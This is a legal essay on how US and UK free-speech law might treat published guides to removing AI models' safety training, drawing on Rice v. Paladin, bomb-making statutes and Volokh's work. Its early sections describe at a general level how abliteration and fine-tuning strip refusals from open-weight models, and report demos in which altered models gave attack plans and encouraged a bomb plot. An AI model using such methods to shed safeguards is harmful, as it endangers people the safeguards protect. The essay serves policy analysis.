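# Restricting Fine-Tuning Recipes and Model-Modification Guides: Crime-Facilitating Speech Law in the United States and the United Kingdom

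## What model-modification guides are and what the law asks about them

A model-modification guide is published instructions for changing how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves. Many are ordinary technical writing that could, for example, help a hospital adapt a general model to handle medical notes. Others explain how to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or how to retrain it to produce harmful material. Courts in the United States and the United Kingdom have heard almost no cases about this second kind of guide, so lawyers reason from older disputes over other dangerous publications, including a manual for contract killers, a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and files for 3D-printing guns.

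### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to what a user types. NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. In training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model's guess at the next word is wrong. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples to change its behaviour, such as making it polite, good at summarising contracts, or unwilling to explain how to build a bomb.

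That unwillingness is one common safeguard, and it is built into the weights. The other is a filter, a separate program that checks requests and replies and blocks the dangerous ones. A company that keeps its weights private controls both. Its users send text to the company's computers and get text back. Some users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards without changing its weights, but the company can watch for these, patch the model and close accounts.

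With an open-weight model, the developer gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person who runs the model at home can switch the filter off. They can also remove the model's refusal training, since fine-tuning put it into the weights and more fine-tuning can take it out. The paper argues that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make them laborious to remove. The developer also cannot recall the model. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's closed GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million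 times a month.

Fine-tuning can also remove protections from closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge, so the danger of a guide depends partly on what the model learned in training. If the developer kept material on biological weapons out of the training text, the altered model may answer questions about them, but poorly. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, but that one implementation was ineffective.

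### How removal became cheap

Removing safeguards used to require a specialist, even when it cost little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* describes an early case in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open model, for under $200 of computing. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues published a paper on how models refuse requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their finding that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. This work led to "abliteration" (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), a family of methods that alter the weights directly so that the model can no longer refuse.

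Software then took over most of the work. The law firm Akerman points out that the underlying research had been public since 2024, and that one free tool automated it, so the process needs no expertise and takes minutes on consumer hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this work once took a senior employee at a leading laboratory and can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is the fullest account of the counter-terrorism worry. It says that the process is uncertain on the largest models and can make them perform worse, but also that people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release.

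NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's total of more than 6,500 for July 2026 includes models under two other labels, so comparing it with NPR's count does not show growth since May. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* began with 8,608 repositories and searched them for altered models. NPR's tenfold rise is the useful figure, but it counts listings and does not show how many people use the models or for what. Developers cannot see that use because the models run on private machines.

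### The dispute over altered models

On April 22, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried some of these models. The House Homeland Security Committee hosted the event with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports. NCITE (2026) says that students and members of Congress typed in scenarios about attacks and explosives and got detailed answers. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the committee, describes the comparison at the centre of NCITE's research. Users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's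 chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got a reply in under three seconds. NCITE (2026) announced another such briefing on Capitol Hill in September.

This test measured whether the models would answer. Neither NCITE nor Politico reported checking whether the answers would have worked, or how much of the information a search engine would have found. *Guardrails Under Test* comes closer to measuring that. In it, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The two models that had lost their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Ordinary models also complied with some requests. Across the sample, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research instead of stating a harmful purpose. On weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models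 produced at least one answer that went beyond what the testers could find in public sources. Altered models are therefore the worst case, but much of the danger exists without any guide to altering them.

A commercial market has also appeared. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, released its latest model on August 31, 2026, and drew wide criticism over the next few days. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company removed the refusal mechanisms from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The company says its models still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers use the model through a web browser or a programming interface, and a co-founder argues that defenders need it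 to imitate attackers and keep pace with them. Wright calls the approach reckless.

It is unclear how much the removal added in this case. About four weeks after the launch, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The paper, from Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, also reported that the original model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Removal matters more when a model has that sort of ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open-weight model of June 2026 only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

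Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool, argues for openness. He told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. More fundamentally, he objects that a handful of companies decide what a model may discuss, and he argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their advantage will become permanent. Some people who worry about altered models partly agree. Schwartz sees legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says that police could use an altered model to simulate attacks.

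Hunter is most troubled by encouragement. Some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb by calling it a great idea, and an isolated person may have no one else to talk to. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards from a model themselves, but that there is a gap between doing that and offering stripped models to everybody. Much of the disagreement is about how large that gap is. If anyone who wants an altered model can easily make one, banning ready-made ones achieves little. But it is people who published methods and tools who made this easy, so attention turns to them. Arditi, whose paper supplied the science, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

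### Six things a person might publish

Someone who has worked out how to remove a model's safeguards, or retrain it for harm, can share that knowledge in at least six forms. The forms differ in how much another person must understand to cause harm with what is shared.

A research paper explains why a method works and reports experiments. To apply the method from the paper alone, a reader must follow the argument, fill in any missing details and write working code. That takes real skill, although AI coding assistants can now do some of the work.

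A prose guide lists steps, in order, for readers who want the result and don't need to know why the steps work. These readers still have to read the steps, carry them out and recover when something breaks. Like any printed manual, the guide has an effect only through a human mind.

A training dataset is a collection of examples, often requests paired with the replies that the model should learn to give. A person could read every line without learning how to fine-tune a model. Someone with the skill or a suitable program must still run the training, which uses the examples to shape what the model learns. Safety researchers use similar collections of harmful requests to test models and to teach them to refuse.

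A script or tool carries out the modification. Programmers can read its source code and learn from it much as they would from a paper, but it works even if the user doesn't read or understand the code.

Modified weights are the finished product, so the user only has to download the file, run the model and prompt it. No human can read a meaning from the billions of numbers in the file.

Private advice to one person may contain less information than any published guide, but an adviser can answer questions and correct mistakes, making up for gaps in the recipient's understanding. An adviser may also know how the recipient intends to use the advice, while the publisher of a paper rarely knows what its readers intend. That knowledge matters because most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

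None of the six forms is itself a crime such as bombing or fraud. After downloading the material, a person must still ask the model a question and act on the answer, and an answer about explosives is useless to someone who cannot follow it. Cyberattacks leave less for the person to do, because a model like GLM-5.3 can write the exploit unaided. The forms can also appear together, since papers often come with code and data, and a page offering modified weights may describe how the uploader made them. Abliteration's service falls outside the list because the company sells access to a model on machines it controls and can stop serving a customer at any time.

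### How US courts test a restriction

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the amendment applies at all, and protection, which is whether the speaker wins if it does. The amendment clearly covers a pamphlet, but its coverage of a program or a file of weights is less clear.

A speaker loses quickly if the speech falls within an unprotected category, one of the few historic classes of speech that government may punish for their content. These include incitement to imminent crime, true threats, fraud, obscenity, child pornography and speech integral to a crime. Courts rarely add to them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to add depictions of animal cruelty, rejecting the government's argument that speech could be made unprotected by weighing its harm against its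 value. Crime-facilitating speech, the law professor Eugene Volokh's term for information that makes a crime easier to commit, is not a category of its own, though some of it falls within the others. Even when speech falls within a category, the government may still have to prove the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness before it punishes someone for a threat.

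The test for a law restricting protected speech depends on what the law targets. *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned an Arizona town with different size limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events. An official had to read a sign to know which limit applied, and the Court held that a law which singles out speech for its topic or message is content-based. Such a law faces strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it.

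Laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content face intermediate scrutiny. The classic example is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who had burned his draft card. Congress had banned destroying draft cards, whatever the motive, to keep the draft running. Under this test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. A law can pass even if a less restrictive alternative exists.

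Much therefore depends on how a court describes the law's target, and the line between the two tests is less clear than they suggest. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, even though the law applies to those sites because of their content. The majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental.

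The timing of a restriction matters as well as its target. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that blocks speech before publication, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes speech afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court threw out an order that had closed down a scandal-mongering newspaper, but said that a government might stop the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Courts have since described a heavy presumption against any prior restraint.

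The suspicion has practical grounds. A judge or official who blocks a publication must guess at harm that has not happened, and the public cannot judge the guess because it never sees the text. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to persuade a jury about words that are already public. Blocking publication also leaves the speaker in a worse position, because someone who defies an injunction can usually be jailed for contempt even if the injunction is later found unconstitutional, whereas a defendant in an ordinary prosecution can argue that the law itself is invalid.

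### How the Article 10 test works

British courts apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, but allows restrictions that meet certain conditions. Courts assess a restriction in a series of steps, without tiers of scrutiny, and *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) shows these steps in order. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for schoolchildren with a frank chapter on sex. Police seized copies, and magistrates convicted him under the obscenity laws.

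The European Court of Human Rights first asked whether the state had interfered with Handyside's freedom of expression, which it obviously had. It then asked whether the interference was "prescribed by law". The Court has explained in later cases that this means people must be able to find the rule and foresee, to a reasonable degree, what it forbids. The interference also needed a legitimate aim from the list in Article 10, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of morals. Britain relied on morals. Finally, the Court asked whether the restriction was necessary, meaning that it answered a pressing social need and was proportionate to its aim. The judges allowed national authorities some discretion, known as the margin of appreciation, and Handyside lost. However, the same judgment contains the Court's best-known defence of free speech,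 that Article 10 extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

For the proportionality step, the UK Supreme Court set out four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that objective?
3. Could the government have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising the objective?
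4. Do the benefits of the measure outweigh its effects on the people whose rights it limits?

The third question resembles the American search for less restrictive means, but British courts defer more to Parliament when they apply it. The fourth requires the open weighing of harm against value that the US Supreme Court declined to use in *Stevens* to create new categories of unprotected speech. Judges give political speech great weight in that balance. In a 2022 case on protest near abortion clinics, the UK Supreme Court held that the terms of an offence can themselves ensure proportionality, so a court trying an individual need not assess it again.

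Article 10 allows prior restraint in principle but requires courts to scrutinize it especially carefully. The Human Rights Act also says a judge should not normally block publication before trial unless the applicant is likely to win. The two countries differ more sharply on remedies. An American court can refuse to enforce an unconstitutional statute. A British court must read an Act of Parliament compatibly with Article 10 as far as it can. If it cannot, the higher courts may declare the Act incompatible, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

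## The contract-killing manual and the US law of crime-facilitating speech

In 1997 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* that the families of three murder victims could sue the publisher of an instruction book the killer had used. *Rice* remains the leading American decision on published instructions for crime, and it binds federal courts in Maryland and four nearby states. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case and has never squarely decided when the First Amendment protects such instructions, so lower courts and scholars argue from *Rice* and from older cases about tax protesters, drug recipes and a picket by ice sellers.

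### The book and the murders

Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, released *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in 1983. Its pseudonymous author explained in 130 pages how to find clients, what to charge them, how to kill and how to avoid arrest. The author also assured hesitant readers that they would feel nothing after the first killing and would come away more confident. Paladin sold about 13,000 copies.

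James Perry of Detroit ordered a copy of the manual in January 1992, together with a Paladin book on silencers. In March 1993 he travelled to Maryland and killed three people in one house: Mildred Horn, her quadriplegic eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry. Trevor had received a settlement of about $2 million for the injuries that paralysed him, and Lawrence stood to get the money if both mother and son died. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, published in full by FindLaw, the judges matched more than a dozen of Perry's steps to passages in the manual, from asking for expenses in advance to scattering the parts of the gun along a road.

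The families sued Paladin under Maryland civil law for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin wanted to win on the First Amendment alone, before any trial about the facts, so the two sides agreed on a set of facts for that purpose only. Paladin conceded that its marketing was meant to attract and assist criminals, and that it had assisted Perry. It also conceded that it "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use the book, as soon as they received it, to plan and carry out murders for hire. The families accepted that Paladin also aimed to sell to crime writers, police officers, criminologists, people who read about crime for fun, and people who fantasise about it without acting. They also accepted that Paladin knew nothing of Perry's plans and had no contact with him beyond the sale.

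This strategy worked at first. The trial judge dismissed the case in 1996, ruling that the book was not incitement. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge noted that Perry killed a year after he bought the book, and found nothing in it commanding readers to kill immediately. The Fourth Circuit unanimously reversed in November 1997 and sent the case back for trial. In May 1999, days before trial, Paladin's insurers settled for several million dollars, so no jury decided whether Paladin had really meant to help murderers. Paladin also agreed to stop selling the book and destroy its remaining copies.

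### Why the incitement test fits instructions badly

The trial judge had relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. This test protects a great deal of angry political speech, on the theory that if no crime is about to happen, listeners have time to cool down and others have time to answer.

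Volokh writes in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that a typical criminal needs the desire to commit the crime, the ability to do it, and either a belief that the risk is acceptable or indifference to it. Advocacy usually builds the desire slowly, and other people can argue against it, whereas instructions provide the ability all at once, and a reader who has learned how to build a bomb can't be argued out of knowing it. Imminence is a poor measure of this danger because a manual is just as useful after a year on the shelf, as Perry's was. A court that applied *Brandenburg* literally would therefore protect nearly every manual, whatever its publisher intended.

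Judge Michael Luttig, who wrote the Fourth Circuit's opinion, thought the trial judge had misread *Brandenburg* as protecting teaching. He wrote that the Supreme Court had spoken only of "mere abstract teaching", by which it meant teaching that violence is morally right or necessary, not teaching someone how to kill. He also pointed out that many ordinary crimes are committed with words, including extortion, perjury and conspiracy. If prosecutors had to prove imminence every time a crime involved speech, *Brandenburg*, a short unsigned opinion about a Klan rally, would have overturned much of the criminal law, and no court had ever read it that way.

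### Speech as part of a crime

Luttig relied not on *Brandenburg* but on a line of cases that begins with *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice sellers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop supplying non-union sellers, an arrangement that Missouri's competition law forbade. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing. Justice Hugo Black, usually a fierce defender of free speech, wrote that the First Amendment does not protect speech used as "an integral part of conduct" that breaks a valid criminal law. Without a limit, this exception would let a legislature outlaw any statement it disliked and then call the statement integral to the crime of making it. The usual limit is that the speech must help bring about some other crime, such as murder or tax fraud.

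Aiding and abetting easily fits that description when a lookout warns a burglar, but it is less clear that it does when a publisher has thousands of unknown readers. Luttig thought earlier cases had answered this question. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the First Amendment gave no automatic defence to a man who sold drug-making instructions by post to customers he had never met. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the same court upheld the convictions of people who distributed a computer program for recording and analysing bets. Luttig concluded that a person who sets out to assist crime doesn't become immune by reaching a wide audience.

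Volokh thinks this was less settled. He argues that courts developed aiding-and-abetting law for helpers who knew whom they were helping, such as a seller of metal-cutting equipment who knows that a particular customer plans to break into a bank. The seller can refuse that customer and still serve everyone else, but a publisher usually cannot. Volokh therefore sees applying the rule to books sold to strangers as extending it. He also rejects the argument that a restriction on speech escapes First Amendment scrutiny because the same law covers physical acts.

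The Supreme Court later took a similar view on that last point in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The government defended a ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups as a regulation of conduct, but the Court applied a more demanding test than the one in the draft-card case because the plaintiffs wanted to teach and advise. The Court still upheld the ban, though only for teaching and advice given under a group's direction or in coordination with it. A general law on aiding crime may therefore face close scrutiny when the only aid is information.

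### How much of *Rice* depends on the stipulations

Paladin conceded both intent and assistance, and the opinion relies on these concessions throughout. Luttig called them astonishing. He reasoned that even if *Brandenburg* did apply, the families could still go to trial, because Paladin had admitted intending that criminals use the book upon receipt. Paladin argued that it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense of knowing that some buyers would be criminals, but Luttig refused to let one side rewrite an agreed statement.

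He also argued that the families could reach a jury without the concessions. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, he found four kinds of evidence that together would allow jurors to infer a purpose of assisting murder. The book declared itself an instruction book on murder, and it encouraged readers to kill. Paladin's mail-order catalogue promised that buyers would learn how to do the job "without getting caught". He also thought the book had no genuine use except to help people kill. He took the catalogue's label, "For academic study only!", as a joke meant to entice buyers.

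The last of these findings is the weakest. Volokh compares the 13,000 copies sold with the roughly 20,000 homicides in the United States in 1983, very few of which were contract killings. Most of the buyers must have been curious people and armchair adventurers, and the families had agreed that Paladin sold to such readers. The other three kinds of evidence are stronger, but few publications would supply them, since most technical manuals don't announce a criminal purpose or encourage the reader to commit a crime.

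Luttig left room to decide later cases differently. He suggested that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a publisher merely knew or could foresee that readers would misuse its information. He assumed that ordinary news reporting could never count as aiding a crime, however detailed it was. He also declined to decide how the law should treat manuals on activities that are lawful, or lawful only in some circumstances, though he expected most suits against their publishers to fail before trial for lack of evidence of intent. The holding itself is narrower than the opinion's angry tone suggests, and covers a publisher who specifically intends to assist murder and provides concrete help with it.

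### Purpose and knowledge in the bomb-making statute

While the case was under way, Congress was considering a law on bomb-making instructions, which Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joe Biden had proposed after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Congress asked the Justice Department to study the problem. In its April 1997 report, the department concluded that the government could not ban such information indiscriminately but could punish people who published it to facilitate crime. It made the same argument to the Fourth Circuit in *Rice*. In 1999 Congress passed the statute, now 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which creates two offences and carries up to 20 years in prison.

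Under the purpose limb, it is a crime to teach people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about this by any means, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The limb can cover information posted publicly online. The government must prove the speaker's intent, but not that the speaker knew of any particular reader who planned an attack.

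Under the knowledge limb, a speaker is guilty if they give the information to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence, even if the speaker does not want the crime to happen. Someone who explains a detonator to a friend for money, knowing that the friend plans such a crime, is guilty even if they hope the friend will not go through with it. A publisher who knows only that some unidentified readers are likely to misuse a chemistry book is not guilty under either limb, because it neither wants the crime nor knows who will commit it.

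In September 2002 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty under the purpose limb and admitted posting bomb-making information to help people make bombs. The computer scientist David Touretzky then republished the same guide. He described himself as a registered Republican with "nothing but contempt" for Austin's politics, and said he wanted the public to be able to judge the prosecution. If that was his real reason, he committed no offence under the purpose limb, although a would-be bomber could learn as much from his copy as from Austin's. Punishing someone who posts a guide in order to cause harm can therefore leave the guide online.

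Other statutes require less. An older federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 231(a), bans teaching people to make or use guns or explosives for riots, and its wording covers a teacher who merely had "reason to know" of that use. But the Fifth Circuit read the law as requiring intent or actual knowledge when it upheld a conviction in *United States v. Featherston* (1972), where the defendants had been teaching people how to make explosives for "the coming revolution". Some states also have a crime of criminal facilitation. New York's version applies to someone who believes he is probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime, and whose help actually assists a felony. (England has its own offences of assisting crime.) Prosecutors have mostly used such laws against people who helped someone they knew, so it is unclear how the laws would apply to a publisher.

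### Where the tax cases divide

Courts have dealt with this problem most often in prosecutions of tax protesters, who often combine political argument with practical advice. In *United States v. Buttorff* (1978), the defendants spoke at large public gatherings about how to escape income tax. The Eighth Circuit agreed that they had not incited imminent lawbreaking under *Brandenburg*, but upheld their convictions because they had gone beyond advocating tax reform and told people what to do.

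In *United States v. Dahlstrom* (1983), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit overturned the convictions of defendants who had promoted a tax shelter and taught people how to set it up. In part of its reasoning, the court treated the instruction as advocacy that the government could punish only if it incited imminent crime. The case offers limited support for protecting instruction, however, because the court also found that the law on such shelters was unsettled. The defendants could hardly have intended to break a rule that no court had yet made clear.

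Two years later, in *United States v. Freeman*, the same court applied different rules to different parts of one defendant's speech. Freeman had run seminars protesting against the tax laws. On some charges, there was evidence that he had criticised the system in general terms, remote from advice to commit any specific crime, and the court said the jury should have been instructed on the First Amendment. On other charges, he had directly helped people prepare and review false returns, and the court said he was not entitled to that instruction. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the First Amendment provides no defence when a speaker's intent and words are so close to a crime in time and purpose that they become part of it.

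*Freeman* offers a sensible way to sort the cases by how close the speech comes to a particular crime, but courts haven't followed it consistently. The speakers in *Buttorff* lost although they were addressing crowds of strangers. In *McCoy v. Stewart* (2002), the Ninth Circuit applied the incitement test and protected a former gang leader who had advised a street gang face to face on keeping discipline and loyalty. When the Supreme Court declined to hear that case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that *Brandenburg* perhaps should not cover speech that "performs a teaching function", and that the Court had never settled the question.

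### What the Supreme Court has required since 2023

Two later decisions make the defendant's purpose more important. Helaman Hansen, the defendant in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), had made nearly $2 million by falsely telling immigrants that they could become citizens through "adult adoption". Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing a non-citizen to enter or stay in the country illegally. The Ninth Circuit struck the law down because its wording seemed to cover much innocent speech, such as telling an undocumented grandmother that she should stay.

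The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, reading it narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "encourages or induces" are old criminal-law terms for soliciting a crime and facilitating one, and that both require an intent to bring about a specific unlawful act. On that reading, the law mostly reached conduct and unprotected speech. The decision confirms that the First Amendment does not protect purposeful facilitation of a particular crime. The Court did not hold that purpose is always necessary, but it upheld this law by finding a purpose requirement that the text didn't plainly contain, which suggests it might read a loosely worded ban on dangerous information the same way.

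In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), which did not involve speech, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over what criminals do with their products, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided and abetted the crimes. It alleged that they knew some dealers were selling to traffickers, kept supplying the gun trade without tighter controls, and designed and named certain guns to appeal to cartel members.

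The Court unanimously held that Mexico's allegations were not enough. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an aider must want the crime to happen, take part in it and try to make it succeed. Knowing that some customers will misuse a product does not meet that standard, and neither does failing to stop them. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted, and the guns that supposedly appealed to cartels also appealed to lawful buyers. Kagan contrasted the case with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company had pushed a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than an honest practice could use.

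Luttig had also relied on *Direct Sales* to show that jurors could infer Paladin's intent from its marketing. That inference now looks weaker for any publication that many law-abiding people also buy. Paladin's ignorance of Perry's plans would also matter, since the Court requires especially extensive participation when a defendant is accused of aiding a whole class of crimes rather than a specific one. But *Smith & Wesson* interprets federal aiding and abetting law, while *Rice* applied Maryland tort law, under which Luttig thought a lower standard of intent might be enough. Several states, including Indiana and Wyoming, also define criminal aiding to include knowing assistance. A prosecutor there could charge a publisher who had no criminal purpose, and a court would then have to decide whether the First Amendment itself requires such a purpose.

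### Volokh's case against relying on intent

Volokh thinks courts went wrong by concentrating on *Hit Man*. His category of crime-facilitating speech includes information that people share with no criminal intent, and information that only helps someone get away with a crime. It covers a murder manual, but also a newspaper story that names a witness, a detective novel with an ingenious poisoning, a computer scientist's paper on a security flaw, and a driver flashing headlights to warn others of a speed trap. He tests each proposed rule against such examples, since a rule that seems right for a murder manual may also restrict the newspaper story.

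Most of this speech is dual-use, and publishers can't tell which readers will misuse it. The dangerous details are often what make the speech valuable. When people showed that a ballpoint pen could open Kryptonite bicycle locks, both thieves and owners learned of the flaw. The manufacturer first issued a bland statement, then offered to exchange the locks for free as the publicity grew. A vague warning would have been easy to dismiss.

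He argues that strict scrutiny doesn't settle how to treat such speech, because the Supreme Court has applied the requirement that a law be narrowly drawn in two ways. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), it refused to let cities ban leaflets to prevent litter, since they could punish the people who dropped them. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), it allowed a ban on all campaigning close to polling places, including harmless campaigning, because officials had no good way to pick out the intimidation and fraud. A ban on a dual-use manual would fail under the first approach because it blocks lawful uses, but it might survive under the second because no narrower ban would work. A judge must therefore decide how much lawful speech the country should give up to stop a crime before the test can produce an answer.

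He therefore looks for a dividing line within the category, and finds a limited one in the value of the speech. A burglar's explanation of an alarm system to a friend who is about to rob a house has almost no lawful value, whether or not the burglar wants the robbery to happen. The same is true of publishing other people's passwords or social security numbers. Beyond such cases he doesn't trust judges to rank speech by its worth, and he would give scientific speech the same protection as political speech. He also distinguishes facts by whether suppressing them would work. It can work for a leaked password, which very few people may know, but removing bomb-making instructions from forty-five of fifty websites will hardly slow anyone down.

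A rule based on knowledge would be far too broad. The publisher of a chemistry reference book knows that criminals use it once the police report finding a copy in a bomb-maker's flat. Volokh draws a comparison with alcohol sales. A shop that sells beer to a child breaks the law, but a brewer that supplies a college town does not, even though it can be quite sure that some of its beer will reach under-age drinkers.

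A rule based on purpose looks much narrower, and the Justice Department and most courts prefer it. Volokh distrusts it because people who publish dangerous information usually want something other than crime, such as money, attention, or the pleasure of defying a censor. Paladin probably wanted to sell books and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only to avoid being sued. Jurors must therefore guess at motives, and they tend to guess the worst about people whose opinions they dislike. Volokh suspects this happened to Eugene Debs, the socialist leader convicted during the First World War for a speech that did not clearly urge anyone to resist the draft.

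A further problem is that the best proof of what speakers want is often what they have said before. Suppose a biochemist writes about how easily people can make an illegal drug, and has also argued that the drug should be legal. A jury might reasonably treat the political argument as proof that the technical article was meant to help drug-makers, while a colleague with no known opinion on legalization could publish the same article without worry. The biochemist's safest course is to stop writing about one of the two subjects, which deprives the public of that work.

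Volokh considers three other ways to draw the line. The first is by how a publisher presents the material. The Supreme Court relied partly on suggestive advertising when it upheld an obscenity conviction in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), but a publisher can change the cover and keep the instructions, and none of the exceptions Volokh finally proposes depends on presentation. The second is imminence, which he thinks has kept incitement law narrow but would not work for information that stays useful for years. The third is the severity of the harm, which he accepts only for the most extreme harms.

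He ends with a rule that protects crime-facilitating speech except in three situations. The government could punish a speaker who informs one person or a small group, knowing they are likely to use the information for crime. It could punish the publication of the few kinds of facts that have almost no lawful use. And it could restrict information capable of causing extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information also has lawful value.

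Volokh adds a footnote about software that matters for technical guides. Lawyers disagree about whether a restriction on computer code is aimed at its content, because a machine can run code that nobody has read. He takes no side, but points out that the dispute doesn't apply to a description of the same algorithm in ordinary language. Such a description is dangerous only because people can understand it, so a law that restricts it restricts speech.

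### The reply for an intent test

Luttig's opinion contains the best answer to this. Without an intent test, he wrote, a person could publish plans for assassinating the president or blowing up a skyscraper, openly admit wanting readers to carry them out, and face no penalty. Volokh's rule seems to allow some of this. His exceptions would probably not have covered Austin's website, because information about explosives has many lawful uses in chemistry and mining, and a single bombing does not cause harm on the scale of a plague. Many people will struggle to see what free speech gains from protecting someone who publishes a bomb recipe in the hope that a reader will use it for a bombing.

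An intent test can also protect speech that Volokh's rule leaves exposed. His exception for extraordinary harm depends on what the information could do, so it could apply to a biologist who publishes a dangerous result in good faith. A purpose test protects that biologist, however alarming the result, but it puts political radicals at risk because a jury might misjudge their motives.

Luttig expected judges to throw out most weak cases before a jury heard them, because novelists, reporters and textbook publishers have obvious lawful reasons for what they write. Volokh replies that this is too optimistic, since a reporter who once defended breaking a law might look guilty when describing how people break it. His objection has merit, but courts could largely address it by requiring proof beyond the speaker's opinions. Evidence that the speaker sought out criminals, tailored advice to their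 plans or took a share of the proceeds would be far more reliable, and resembles the active participation the Supreme Court looked for in *Smith & Wesson*. Volokh's objections are strongest when the government relies mainly on the speaker's politics to prove purpose.

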